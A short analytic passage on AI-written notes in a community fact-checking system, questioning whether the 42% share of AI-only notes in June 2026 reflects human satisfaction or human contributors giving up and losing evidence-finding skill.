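Of the posts with a helpful note in June 2026, 42% had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that human contributors were satisfied and saw no need to write their own. Some may instead have given up because a bot usually posted a note first. People who stop writing notes also get less practice at finding evidence, a skill they need when rating AI notes.
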